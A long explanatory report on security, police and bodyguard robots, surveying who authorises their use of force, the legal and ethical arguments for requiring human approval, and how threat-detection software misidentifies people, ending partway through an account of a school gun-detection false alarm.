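# Human approval of force by security and bodyguard robots, and how errors injure bystanders

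## What security robots do today and who makes the decision to use force

A security robot patrols or guards a place, usually with cameras, microphones and a data link to a person elsewhere. Shopping centres, car parks, airports and housing blocks have used them since the mid-2010s, and police bomb squads have driven simpler machines since the 1980s. Most security robots can only watch, talk and call for help. A few carry a weapon, such as an electric prod, tear gas or a net launcher, and some are heavy and fast enough to hurt people without one.

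Companies and police forces that make or use armed robots usually say that a person decides when to use the weapon. How much this protects people depends on what the software has determined before the person decides.

Suppose a guard robot is standing next to its client outside a hotel, and a man runs towards the client with something in his hand. It may be a knife or the phone the client left in a taxi.

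*Use of force* means physical action meant to stop, move, restrain, hurt or kill a person, including spray, electric shock, ramming and gunfire. A robot that rolls into someone's path to block them has used force, even if they stop unharmed. Shouting at someone or bumping into them by accident is not use of force, although an accidental bump can still break a bone.

A *bystander* is anyone harmed or put at risk who is not a lawful target of the force. This includes a woman walking past with a pram, and the client if the spray drifts back. If the running man is holding the phone, he is also a bystander because he was never a threat, even though the robot aimed at him and hit him.

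### Robots that watch and report

The best-known patrol robot is the K5 from Knightscope, a Californian company. It stands five feet tall and weighs 300 to 400 pounds, according to WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*. If it spots, say, a person at night in a garage that should be empty, it sends an alert to Knightscope's employees. They look at the video and choose what happens next, which might be a warning announcement or a call to the police. Knightscope's co-founder Stacy Stephens says that the robots carry no form of deadly force, as CTV News reported in *Security robots are starting to join the ranks of human guards*. That is narrower than saying they carry no weapon, but the equipment that CTV News lists is all cameras, sensors and audio. Outside the hotel, a K5 could film the running man and play him a warning. (Its weight is another matter: in 2016 a K5 ran over a toddler's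 foot at a shopping centre.)

Daxbot, a lesser-known company based in Oregon, also makes security robots. In 2026, Salem put three of them in a downtown parking garage for three months, where they recorded number plates, photographed badly parked cars and shared data with the police. In Tempe, Arizona, a Daxbot ordered an onlooker to leave the premises, and *America's Funniest Home Videos* later showed his video of himself outwitting it.

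Both stories come from 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published in August 2026 with the nonprofit newsroom Proof News. To count these machines, Proof News searched press reports and contacted contract holders. It found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The count is a minimum, because this method would miss a robot in a private apartment complex that never made the news. Knightscope, in its *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026), claims 434 clients in 42 states and more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents in Network", but does not specify how many of those are patrol robots. The true number on patrol is probably well above 21 and well below 10,000.

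The reasons for the cancellations were more mundane than the fears about robot police. Dublin, Ohio, ran a K5 in a parking garage from July 2025 until 12 May 2026. Knutsson (2026), a technology columnist at Fox News, reports that its patrols led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases, and that it ultimately cost the city $67,548. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month in 2024, but according to 404 Media, the robot did not respond efficiently to door alarms.

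South Korea's National Police Agency wants 45 billion won, about $33.6 million, for 300 patrol robots in 2027, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Police to push ahead with $33M patrol robot plan* (2026). That is about $112,000 per robot and slightly more than one robot per precinct. The robots would patrol and detect unusual situations. One pilot robot missed its launch date after its spoken fire alert kept failing, and another breaks down so often that a member of parliament has questioned the whole plan.

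Robots have worked at road junctions in Hangzhou, in eastern China, since 1 May 2026. The city's police say the robots have discouraged more than 230,000 traffic offences, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). A humanoid model joined the patrols at the city's marathon on 1 November and made traffic gestures and broadcast safety advice, according to Global Times's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026).

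Bantian, a district of Shenzhen, opened a robot police station in September 2026 with humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and driverless patrol cars. Officials say the machines assist officers and do not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Fraza notes in *Роботи-поліцейські почали патрулювати вулиці Шеньчженя* that nothing in the announcement indicates that the robots may detain anyone or use force on their own.

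Dubai's driverless patrol car, the DPR2, comes closest to the scene outside the hotel. Its makers say it can detect street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. It then alerts the police operations room and officers take over, as Gulf News reported in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026). The DPR2 might well flag the running man, rightly or wrongly, but any action against him after that would come from a police officer.

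### Police robots that an officer steers

Bomb-disposal robots work by *teleoperation*: a person steers the robot and controls its tools remotely, using cameras and a data link. The newest of these robots to spread is Spot, a 75-pound four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that costs $100,000 and up. Boston Dynamics says more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada use it (Kelly, 2025, *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*). About 2,000 Spots are in use worldwide, mostly by industrial customers. Transcend Robotics, which sells robots that climb stairs and breach doors, told WORLD that 300 to 400 law enforcement agencies use them.

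Officers mostly use these machines to look at things they would rather not approach, but they sometimes use them for more. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, after a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers, police sent in Spot to corner him and then used tear gas. Spot was unarmed in Kelly's account, but police used it to stop the man from moving, so this counts as force under the definition above.

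When police used robots against suspects in Lubbock, Texas, and in Dallas, people chose both the target and the force. In Lubbock, a man who had broken his parole barricaded himself in a motel room and exchanged gunfire with police. According to WORLD, officers sent a wheeled, one-armed robot, which shot tear gas through the window. The man jumped out, and the remote operators rolled the robot on top of him and held him there until officers could arrest him. The most extreme use came in Dallas in 2016, when police killed a gunman with a bomb that a robot carried.

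### Drones, armed patrol robots and bodyguards

Some machines carry a *less-lethal weapon*, which is meant to incapacitate without killing but can still kill. They include remotely piloted drones with irritant spray, some of which companies have offered to schools for use against an armed attacker. A handful of ground robots, nearly all of them Chinese, also carry such weapons, but it is important to check whether each one is in service, on trial or only advertised.

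An armed security robot has already worked among ordinary travellers. AnBot, a 75 kg patrol robot with an "electric riot fork", started work at Shenzhen airport in September 2016, according to Beijing Review's *First Security Robot in Service* (2016).

The RT-G, a robot on trial with Chinese police, is a 125 kg ball that rolls at up to 35 kilometres an hour. Its developers have fitted it with net guns, tear spray and smoke bombs. It patrolled a shopping area in Wenzhou with officers in December 2024, but it is unclear whether a person was controlling it. Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024) describes a clip in which the ball moves without human control. New Atlas' *Chinese police trial amphibious crime-fighting robot sphere* concludes from the videos that somebody was steering it remotely. heise online's *Fighting crime*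 describes a robot that recognises wanted criminals and either informs officers or incapacitates the suspects with its own weapons. That is a description of the robot's purpose, and none of the three articles reports that it has used a weapon on anyone.

NEXWISE, a Chinese company, demonstrated a robot dog with a net launcher at a Beijing trade fair in August 2026. The launcher has a range of five to ten metres, and the company is marketing it to schools, hospitals and banks, as Global Times reported in *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026). In another demonstration, in December 2025, the EngineAI T800, a full-size humanoid without a net launcher, walked with Shenzhen police. The authorities quickly said that this was a test and not regular service, according to Press.lv's *Робот вышел в патруль с полицией*.

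Robots built specifically as bodyguards still exist only in advertising. On 21 October 2026 Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, released a one-minute video of a humanoid called the H2-X Kung Fu Legend Guardian. The robot kicks its way through a scrapyard, disarms a man holding a knife and lifts the front of a car off a trapped dummy. The rescues use props, and Unitree has announced no price or sales plan, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'*. TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* (2026) gives the robot almost no chance of passing consumer certification. American buyers would also face the Federal Communications Commission's ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, imposed in the summer of 2026, according to Associated Press' *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display*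 (2026).

Unitree has not said whether the robot in the video acted on its own or followed a planned routine, or whether it can detect a threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026). The company tells customers to stay at least two to three metres away while the robot is in action. This is awkward for a bodyguard, whose client is the person most likely to be closer than that. Unitree lists the ordinary H2, the model the robot is based on, at $29,900, but nobody seems to have sold a humanoid bodyguard yet.

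### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about armed machines classify them by the human's role in the decision to use force. With a *human in the loop*, the robot cannot use force until a person approves that particular use. The robot outside the hotel sends a picture of the running man to an operator and does not spray him until she presses a button.

With a *human on the loop*, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Here the robot counts down and sprays the man at zero unless the operator presses a button to stop it. The screen, operator and button can be the same as when the robot needs her approval to spray. But if she is away from the screen, this robot will spray him, whereas one that needs her approval will not.

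*Human out of the loop* means that the robot selects the person and uses force with nobody able to intervene in time. A man running at five metres a second covers fifteen metres in three seconds. If the countdown robot's operator needs four seconds to look up, understand the picture and press the button, the human is out of the loop in practice, even if the manufacturer advertises the robot as having a human on the loop.

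There is no documented case of a security robot using a weapon on a member of the public without a human decision. The mishaps 404 Media recounts are an injury to a child's foot and a K5 falling into a fountain, and in Lubbock the operators were in charge throughout. This is decent evidence that such events are rare or have not happened. The evidence is weaker because the confusion over the RT-G suggests that outsiders often can't reliably tell who controls these machines.

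People apply the three labels to whole robots, which is a weakness because a person may control one step and not the next. AnBot's software, for example, decides where to patrol and tries to recognise illegal activity and identify fugitives, but only its remote operators can fire the shock weapon, according to Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot*. People's Daily, the state newspaper, described the firing the same way, Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China's Dalek-like anti-riot security robot attracts widespread ridicule* (2016). NEXWISE divides the work similarly. The dog identifies the target, a person fires the net by remote control, and guards at the scene deal with whoever is caught. With Spot, an officer makes the decisions on a tablet while built-in sensors handle navigation.

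If an AnBot were stationed outside the hotel, its software would pick the running man out of the crowd, drive the robot towards him and show him on a screen. The operator would decide only whether to shock him. If the camera were pointing at the man, she might never see the client waving back and patting an empty pocket. A human would be in the loop for the decision to fire, but the software would have handled nearly everything that led up to it.

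Autonomous driving deserves the same suspicion, because a heavy robot that steers itself through a crowd can knock somebody over before anyone has asked for permission to fire. When a robot's weight is the weapon, as when the Lubbock machine pinned a man to the ground, whoever controls its movement also controls the use of force.

### The steps of a use of force

A more useful question, then, is who controls each of the six steps. A mistake in an early step affects the later ones unless someone catches it.

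1. Recognising a threat. Cameras and software single out the running man and classify the thing in his hand. If they take a phone for a knife, every later step works on the wrong man.
2. Choosing a response. The robot or its operator settles on a warning, a blocked path, spray or something worse. A shout might have been enough.
3. Human approval. The operator sees what the robot sends her and says yes or no, usually in seconds and with less of the scene in view than a guard on the pavement would have.
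4. Remote control. Someone, or some software, has to steer, aim and, if the man holds up the phone, stop. The picture may arrive late or the connection may drop.
5. Physical effect. Spray drifts, nets miss and heavy machines take a while to stop. The woman with the pram can get hurt here even if the man really did have a knife.
6. Record. Video and logs show afterwards who decided what, provided that the robot kept them and that its owner hands them over.

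## The arguments for and against requiring a human decision

Manufacturers and police forces mostly advertise the third of the six steps in a use of force, when a person approves or refuses it. Writers on armed robots disagree about why this step matters, and their reasons lead to different rules. Some want a person to approve every use of force, some would accept a person who watches and can press stop, and some think the robot should have no weapon at all.

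Most of these writers have police or soldiers in mind, but most security robots are privately owned. In most countries, private guards have few rights to use force beyond those of any other citizen, so an argument for restricting police robots usually applies at least as strongly to guard robots.

### Judging whether force is necessary

Under human rights law, force used by police must be necessary (unavoidable for a lawful aim) and proportionate (no greater than the threat warrants). Both requirements appear in the United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which are influential but not a treaty.

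Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, applies the tests to police who act through a machine. He splits necessity into three questions taken from Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN: would anything milder work, is this the smallest amount of force that would work, and is the threat only seconds away? Outside the hotel, that means asking whether a shout would stop the running man, whether one short burst of spray would be enough, and whether he is still running. Proportionality means weighing the likely harm to the man and anyone nearby, including the woman with the pram, against the danger to the client.

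American courts judge police force by a test from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car, and Graham was left with a broken foot and other injuries, although nobody had robbed the shop. The Court ruled that judges must assess force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene" and allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

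The argument from judgement starts with cases like Graham's. Whether force is lawful depends on what someone is doing and why. Software can't reliably work that out from a camera picture, and a person can at least do it better, so a person should decide.

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), Peter Asaro, who studies technology at the New School in New York, makes this case to robot designers. He concedes that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but thinks much of what the law on police force requires is subtler than recognising a gesture. He calls the question of whether and how to design such encounters the "deadly design problem", and argues that researchers should stop designing robots that use violent force against people.

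Graham's case is awkward because human beings misread him. Nobody should expect a robot to be perfect if the guard it replaces isn't. Heyns (2017), *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, makes this point about war, arguing that the fair comparison is with a human in the same situation, because humans make mistakes "in a disconcerting number of cases". If a robot sprayed fewer innocent people than guards do, the claim that people judge better would be false, at least for that robot in that place. The answer could easily differ between detecting gunfire and judging a man reaching into his jacket.

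Human judgement can also suffer because the person who approves a robot's force usually isn't standing next to it. Enemark worries that an officer watching only through a drone's camera will miss a suspect's demeanour. He also notes that a strict reading of *Graham* would leave this officer with no defence of reasonableness, because he isn't "on the scene". An operator who never sees the client waving back at the running man has no better grounds for judging than the software that sent her the picture. If a human is required for their judgement, they need a good enough view and enough time to use it.

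### A robot has no life to defend

Police who shoot someone usually say that they feared for their lives. Asaro argues in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that "a robot has no right to self-defense", and asks why it would then be justified in using lethal force. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, says in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions* that the law on police force assumes a human is making decisions about an immediate human threat, and that it is unclear what counts as reasonable when the police are far away. An interview in University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime* suggests that police might need more cautious rules for robots, since a suspect can't kill one.

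This seems right but incomplete. If a drunk man attacks a patrol robot with a baseball bat in an empty car park, the robot's owner loses only property, so the robot shouldn't blind the man to save its cameras.

This argument rules out force to protect the robot itself, but a bodyguard robot would almost always use force to protect its client. The law generally allows people to use reasonable force to defend others, such as a client threatened by a man with a knife outside a hotel. The same reasoning applies to a robot that protects a crowd from a gunman.

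A remotely operated robot can wait longer than an officer on the scene before using force. Page (2022) explains in *Defensive Killing by Police* that American police experts often defend officers who shot an unarmed person after misreading a hand movement. They argue that an officer who waits to see the gun may be dead before he can respond. An officer who works through a drone isn't in that danger. Enemark points out that some people whom police shot by mistake were reaching for a phone, and a remote officer could watch until the phone appeared.

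The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument that machines might hit fewer civilians than soldiers do. For that reason, he defends the use in war, under certain circumstances, of weapons that select their own targets. Heyns draws a different conclusion but accepts that machines may avoid mistakes and even atrocities that humans commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. He calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low".

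Arkin's claim about the benefit of not being afraid is a better argument for sending a robot than for letting it decide when to use force. An operator in a control room is not in danger either, so she can also wait to see what someone is holding. Most of the benefit is therefore available when a human makes the decision. However, an operator may be tired at the end of a night shift, or furious with someone who has just spat at the camera. Software would have an advantage in those cases, provided that it could also tell a phone from a knife.

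According to a commentary on the Dallas bombing in the politics blog Duck of Minerva, keeping the operator away from the scene removes the pressure to shoot first. A robot that can deliver a bomb can also usually deliver tear gas. On this view, it is troubling if police can try non-lethal force without risking innocent lives but kill the suspect anyway.

The advantage of waiting for approval shrinks when someone other than the robot is in danger. If a man is firing into a crowd once a second and an operator takes eight seconds to approve force, the man fires eight more shots. Anyone who wants a human to approve every use of force has to accept that people could sometimes die because of the delay.

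It is hard to say how often removing human approval would save useful time. Enemark thinks an armed drone would probably be justified against a lone sniper firing from a tall building with no bystanders near him. But this is about the easiest decision an operator could face, and she would probably already be watching, so approval might take only a second or two. He is much more doubtful about using armed drones against hostage-takers and suspected suicide bombers, where he would rather have an officer present who can talk, accept a surrender or look closely at the suspect. In those cases, the delay comes from finding out what is going on, which would take just as long without a human decision.

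The hotel case is harder than the other two. A man is running with an object that might be a phone, and there are three seconds to decide whether to use force to protect the client. Waiting protects the man if he is innocent but endangers the client if he isn't. Software that decides in a tenth of a second can watch him for longer before deciding, which helps only if the extra watching makes its decision more accurate.

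### Spring guns and other traps

Long before robots existed, people set up guns that fired at trespassers without a human deciding to shoot. In 1967 Marvin Katko broke into an empty farmhouse in Iowa to take some old bottles and jars. Its owners, the Brineys, were tired of break-ins and had tied a shotgun to a bed, with a wire running from the trigger to the bedroom door. When Katko opened the door, the gun fired and badly injured his leg. He sued, a jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

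The court reasoned that the law puts human safety above property, and that an owner may do with a device only what he could lawfully have done in person. Mr Briney would have had no right to shoot a man for stealing jars even if he had been in the room, so the trap was not unlawful simply because nobody was there to judge who got shot.

*People v. Ceballos* (1974) provides an argument for requiring a human decision. The California Supreme Court upheld Ceballos's conviction after his trap pistol shot a teenage boy in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been at home. The court replied that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, which a device can't do, and that the next person through the door could be a child or a firefighter.

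Unlike a trap gun, a robot with cameras might recognise a firefighter's uniform. It can also give a warning, or use a bright light instead of a bullet. If the recognition works, these abilities are a good answer to the concern in *Ceballos* that a trap gun fires at anyone who comes through the door.

Better sensors alone are a much weaker answer to *Katko*, where the mistake was in the choice of response, the second of the six steps. The Brineys' trap hit the sort of person they had set it for. A perfect camera would have confirmed that Katko was a burglar, but shooting him would still have been unlawful.

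On the other hand, the traps in both cases used deadly force to protect buildings and belongings. A robot that sprays a man who is attacking its client uses a less-lethal weapon to protect a person. This might well be lawful under the rule in *Katko* if the client could lawfully have sprayed the man himself, and the rule does not require a human to press the button.

Less-lethal weapons don't remove the difficulty. In a UN statement that appears in the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014), Heyns insists that force must be the minimum the circumstances require, even when it is unlikely to kill. He points to people who have died or suffered serious injuries because someone misused a supposedly less lethal weapon. So the spring-gun cases apply fairly directly to a robot that guards an empty warehouse with orders to spray anyone who enters after midnight, because it is still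 a trap, even with a better trigger and a milder weapon. They are much less relevant to a bodyguard robot.

### Responsibility and dignity

In the same statement, Heyns asks who is responsible when force goes wrong and police officers had little personal involvement. He includes private security firms as well as police, because companies were already selling armed drones to both for guarding buildings and controlling demonstrations. The argument is that somebody must answer for each use of force, and requiring a human decision identifies that person. If a robot chose the target and fired by itself, the owner could blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could blame the software's unpredictable behaviour.

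In a commentary on Dallas, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, agrees that remote control avoids the problem. A person controlled the Dallas robot throughout, so the legal position was the same as if he had placed the bomb by hand.

Katko v. Briney suggests that liability can be assigned even when no person decides to fire. The owners of an Iowa farmhouse had to pay Katko for injuries from a spring gun they had set, although nobody was there to pull the trigger. A legislature could similarly make the owner of an armed robot pay for every injury it causes, whatever the software did. Bystanders might then get their money faster than if they had to prove an operator's mistake.

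People want more than money from accountability, however. The test in *Graham* is whether an officer acted reasonably given what he knew, so there must be an officer who knew something and acted on it. A court can ask an operator why she pressed the button. If the robot fired by itself, the court can only examine choices that engineers and managers made months earlier, about people they had never seen. But a company can also hire someone to approve every request without judging it, so that it has a person to blame.

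Heyns separates the question of whether machines can pick targets properly from the question of whether they should. He says that even if fully autonomous weapons became better than humans at targeting and could save many lives, the rights to life and dignity would still forbid them. This argument from dignity doesn't depend on finding anybody to blame. His test is "meaningful human control", which means that humans are the real decision-makers, to the extent that someone can hold them accountable.

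He has applied this to policing too. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, a UN report on demonstrations that he co-wrote says officials must "remain personally in control" of the release of force. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view. In the summary of its report, available as Creamer Media's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it argues that most of the risks of autonomous weapons infringe basic principles of human rights law, and that this matters outside war because it expects police to use them. The report covers weapons that select and attack people based on sensor data rather than human input, so it doesn't cover a net launcher that a guard fires by remote control.

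The dignity argument has critics, several of whom are listed in Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*.

 

Requiring a human decision for the sake of dignity can mean that more bystanders are hurt. Suppose that guards in a city wrongly spray ten people a year, and that robots acting alone would wrongly spray four. A rule that keeps the guards would leave six more innocent people a year with burning eyes, and most of them would probably rather have had the robot. Heyns openly accepts this kind of trade for lethal weapons, where he thinks an algorithm should never have the power of life and death over a person. The trade is harder to accept for a net or a flashing light, because the person targeted can go home afterwards and complain.

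### Force without risk to the operator

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sees the operator's safety as a danger, though Arkin's supporters might count it as an advantage. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, Stanley (2016) writes that the group's biggest concern is overuse, because robots make deadly force easier to apply and less risky for officers. Stanley warns that some officers will abuse robots as they get cheaper and more common.

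Asaro worries that one hostage rescue by a robot could justify using robots far more often, and he cites SWAT teams as a precedent. American police created these teams for bank robberies and armed riots, and now mostly use them to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. The precedent shows that police find new uses for equipment they already have, but not that safety makes officers careless, because drug raids are dangerous for the officers.

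Some evidence points the other way. Enemark cites a "drastic reduction in the use of force" in Northern Ireland after police there received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. Officers who felt safer used less force, but they were still on the street, and their new equipment could not fire anything. *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, found that officers felt distant from their profession's core purpose of serving and protecting people but kept a strong commitment to its moral values. This is mildly reassuring, but the study examined how officers see their work and did not measure how often they use force.

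Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, also suggests that suspects might face less risk of injury if robots help police carry out safer arrests, detentions and searches.

A robot's limited tools may matter more than its operator's attitude. Enemark says that police mostly use their hands, such as to push someone with a palm or hold an arm behind the back. An armed drone can't do either, so its force has to start with something like a Taser, a rubber bullet or a chemical spray. A guard outside the hotel could stop the running man with an arm, but even a kind and careful operator with a spray button can only talk to him or spray him.

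The ACLU's recommendations, which Common Dreams (2022) republished, would ban weapons on police robots and forbid the robots to use any force against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them". They would still allow ordinary bomb-disposal robots. The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, proposes a moratorium that would also stop agencies from using robots to physically threaten people. Either rule would have barred the Lubbock police from pinning a man down with their robot, even though people made every decision.

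### How people judge a robot that decides alone

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues have tested how the public reacts to a guard robot with a weapon. In *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), 200 people watched a two-minute video of a robot at a checkpoint. The robot checks three men's badges, lets two of them through and tells the third to go to the main security office. He looks confused and walks towards the robot, which gives him a final warning. When he comes closer to scan his badge again, the robot announces that force is authorised and shines a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covers his eyes and retreats.

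The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. A human guard would probably have asked him what was wrong.

People thought the robot was fairly good at its job but didn't think it cared about anyone. On a scale from 1 to 7, men rated its ability at 4.30 on average and women at 4.73. For benevolence, which roughly means caring about people's welfare, the averages were only 2.62 and 3.11. Women also said they trusted the robot more. The differences between men and women were statistically significant but small, and they seem less important than the low benevolence scores.

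The participants then rated how much they would like to use such a robot in eleven settings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| Crowd control at a military event | 2.75 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
| Hospital | 2.40 |
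| Crowd control at a public event | 2.36 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

Only three settings scored above the midpoint of 3, and all three are places where visitors expect to show a badge. People liked the robot least in their own homes and in the places where bystanders are most common, which would probably make bodyguard robots hard to sell.

These numbers don't show that people want a human to approve the force, because everyone watched the same robot decide alone. The researchers also didn't check whether viewers believed the robot could hurt anybody. *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust* used a similar video with 316 people to study how personality affects trust. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) came closer to the question of approval in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, where they varied how much authority the robot had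 to decide and how benevolent its intentions were, with 340 participants. A shopping centre could use research like this to choose a robot its customers would tolerate, but not to find out which robot would injure fewer of them.

### Which rule each argument supports

The argument from judgement supports human approval of every use of force if the approver can see enough to judge. If not, it supports sending a human guard. It is also the argument most likely to weaken with time. If software became clearly better than people at telling threats from misunderstandings, human supervision might be enough, without approval of each use of force.

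Accountability and dignity are also reasons to require human approval, and better software wouldn't weaken them in the same way. Supervision is a poor substitute for approval for these purposes, because if the countdown robot sprays a man when the operator doesn't press stop, nobody has decided to spray him. Heyns's phrase "meaningful human control" could include some supervision, but probably not a three-second countdown.

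The spring-gun cases support a weaker rule than requiring a human decision. They weigh heavily against leaving a weapon unattended to protect property, but a supervisor able to intervene in practice would address much of the concern in *Ceballos*. Under these cases, shooting someone to protect a few jars would be unlawful even with human approval.

If tests that put guards and robots in the same situations showed that Arkin is right, his claim would support letting the robot act under supervision. The harm delay can cause supports a narrower exception for a shooting in progress, where the threat is obvious and every second matters. Neither argument is a good reason to let a robot decide alone whether to use force against a man running with something in his hand.

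The point about self-defence is that a robot may not hurt people to protect itself, even with an operator's approval.

Only the ACLU's argument implies that security robots should carry no weapons. If the danger is that force will be overused, human approval does little to prevent it, because the person who approves it risks nothing by doing so. The argument depends on a prediction about how operators will behave, and there is little evidence for that prediction. But following it would change little for most security robots now in service, which have no weapons.

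## How software recognises a threat and selects the wrong person

When a man runs towards a client outside a hotel, software usually has to find him in the picture, classify the object in his hand, perhaps identify him, estimate what he means to do and propose a response before anyone can sensibly approve force. A mistake at any of these steps can make him a target even if he is only returning a phone.

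Most of the evidence about software misidentifying threats comes from fixed cameras. Hundreds of American school buildings use software that searches camera images for weapons, and a robot could run similar software. A false alarm at a school sends people to check, but it could lead an armed robot to aim its weapon.

### Scores and thresholds

Recognition software usually draws a box around part of the picture and attaches a label and a score, such as "person, 0.83". Its developer or owner picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores lower. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To get fewer of both, the owner needs a better detector or a better picture.

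The software's first job is to find people, and its threshold sets how confident it must be before it counts something as a person. With a high threshold, it ignores posters and shop-window dummies, but it may also miss a child half hidden behind a suitcase. The best setting depends on what the robot does next. The threshold should be low when the robot is trying to keep clear of people, because stopping for a dummy wastes only a few seconds, and high when it is choosing someone to spray. If a manufacturer uses one high setting for both purposes, the robot may spray a man without detecting the woman with a pram behind him.

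### Detecting a weapon

An early gun detector shows how much the threshold matters. In *Firearm Detection and Segmentation Using an Ensemble of Semantic Neural Networks*, Egiazarov, Zennaro and colleagues (2020) trained four small neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to each detect a different part of an AR-15-style rifle: the stock, magazine, barrel or receiver (the central housing). They tested each network on 100 pictures that contained its part and 100 that contained no gun, and counted any score above a threshold of 0.5 as a detection.

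The barrel network found 99 of the 100 barrels but flagged 46 of the 100 gun-free pictures. The receiver network flagged only 5 gun-free pictures but missed 18 receivers.

The user decides how many parts the software must find before it raises an alarm. Egiazarov and colleagues suggest one part for critical situations and several for calmer ones. If the four networks made their mistakes independently of each other, the test results would imply these rates:

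| Parts needed for an alarm | Rifles found | Gun-free pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | almost 100% | 66% |
| Two | 99.9% | 20% |
| Three | 95% | 2.4% |
| Four | 64% | 0.08% |

In the first row, two thirds of harmless pictures set off an alarm. In the last row, hardly any do, but the system misses more than a third of rifles. The networks all process the same picture, so an umbrella might fool several of them at once, and requiring more parts would probably help less than one would expect from the table.

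Commercial detectors are much better than this now, but their makers still have to choose a threshold. Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches school cameras for guns, says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. That policy is reasonable if an alarm only puts a picture on somebody's screen, but the same threshold would be reckless on a robot that sprayed whoever it flagged.

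No detection threshold helps when the camera can't see the weapon. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was running but missed the gun because he never brandished it in view of a camera that was running the software, as the company confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A robot has the same problem with a knife in a pocket, and experts told Undark that knives and small weapons are hard for these systems to detect even in plain view.

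It is hard to find out how often the commercial systems are wrong. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. In schools, they have mistaken a clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes, one of Omnilert's competitors, says that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but the count includes fake ones. A school may well want to be alerted to a replica pistol, but the same detection would be an error for a robot deciding whether to spray a boy who is holding a water pistol.

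Buyers should not rely on advertising either. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that bars Evolv, a maker of walk-through scanners, from making unsupported claims about its products. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, had carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners in his backpack and, according to police, attacked a classmate with it.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

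On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was with three friends and had a bag of Doritos. Just after 7 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' later lawsuit, the alert had a confidence score of 90%.

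Two groups of people checked the image that the gun detection software had flagged. Omnilert's own monitoring team looked first and thought it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesman said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The team sent school officials the image, a short video and the camera's location. The school system's director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a police sergeant then reviewed them. They saw no gun and cancelled the alert by 7.06, two minutes after it went out, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

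That should have ended the matter, but the alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, and the school's principal had also seen it. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found she had opened the video on her phone and enlarged the image but hadn't noticed the text message cancelling the alert. At 7.17 she contacted the police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so he called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7.23.

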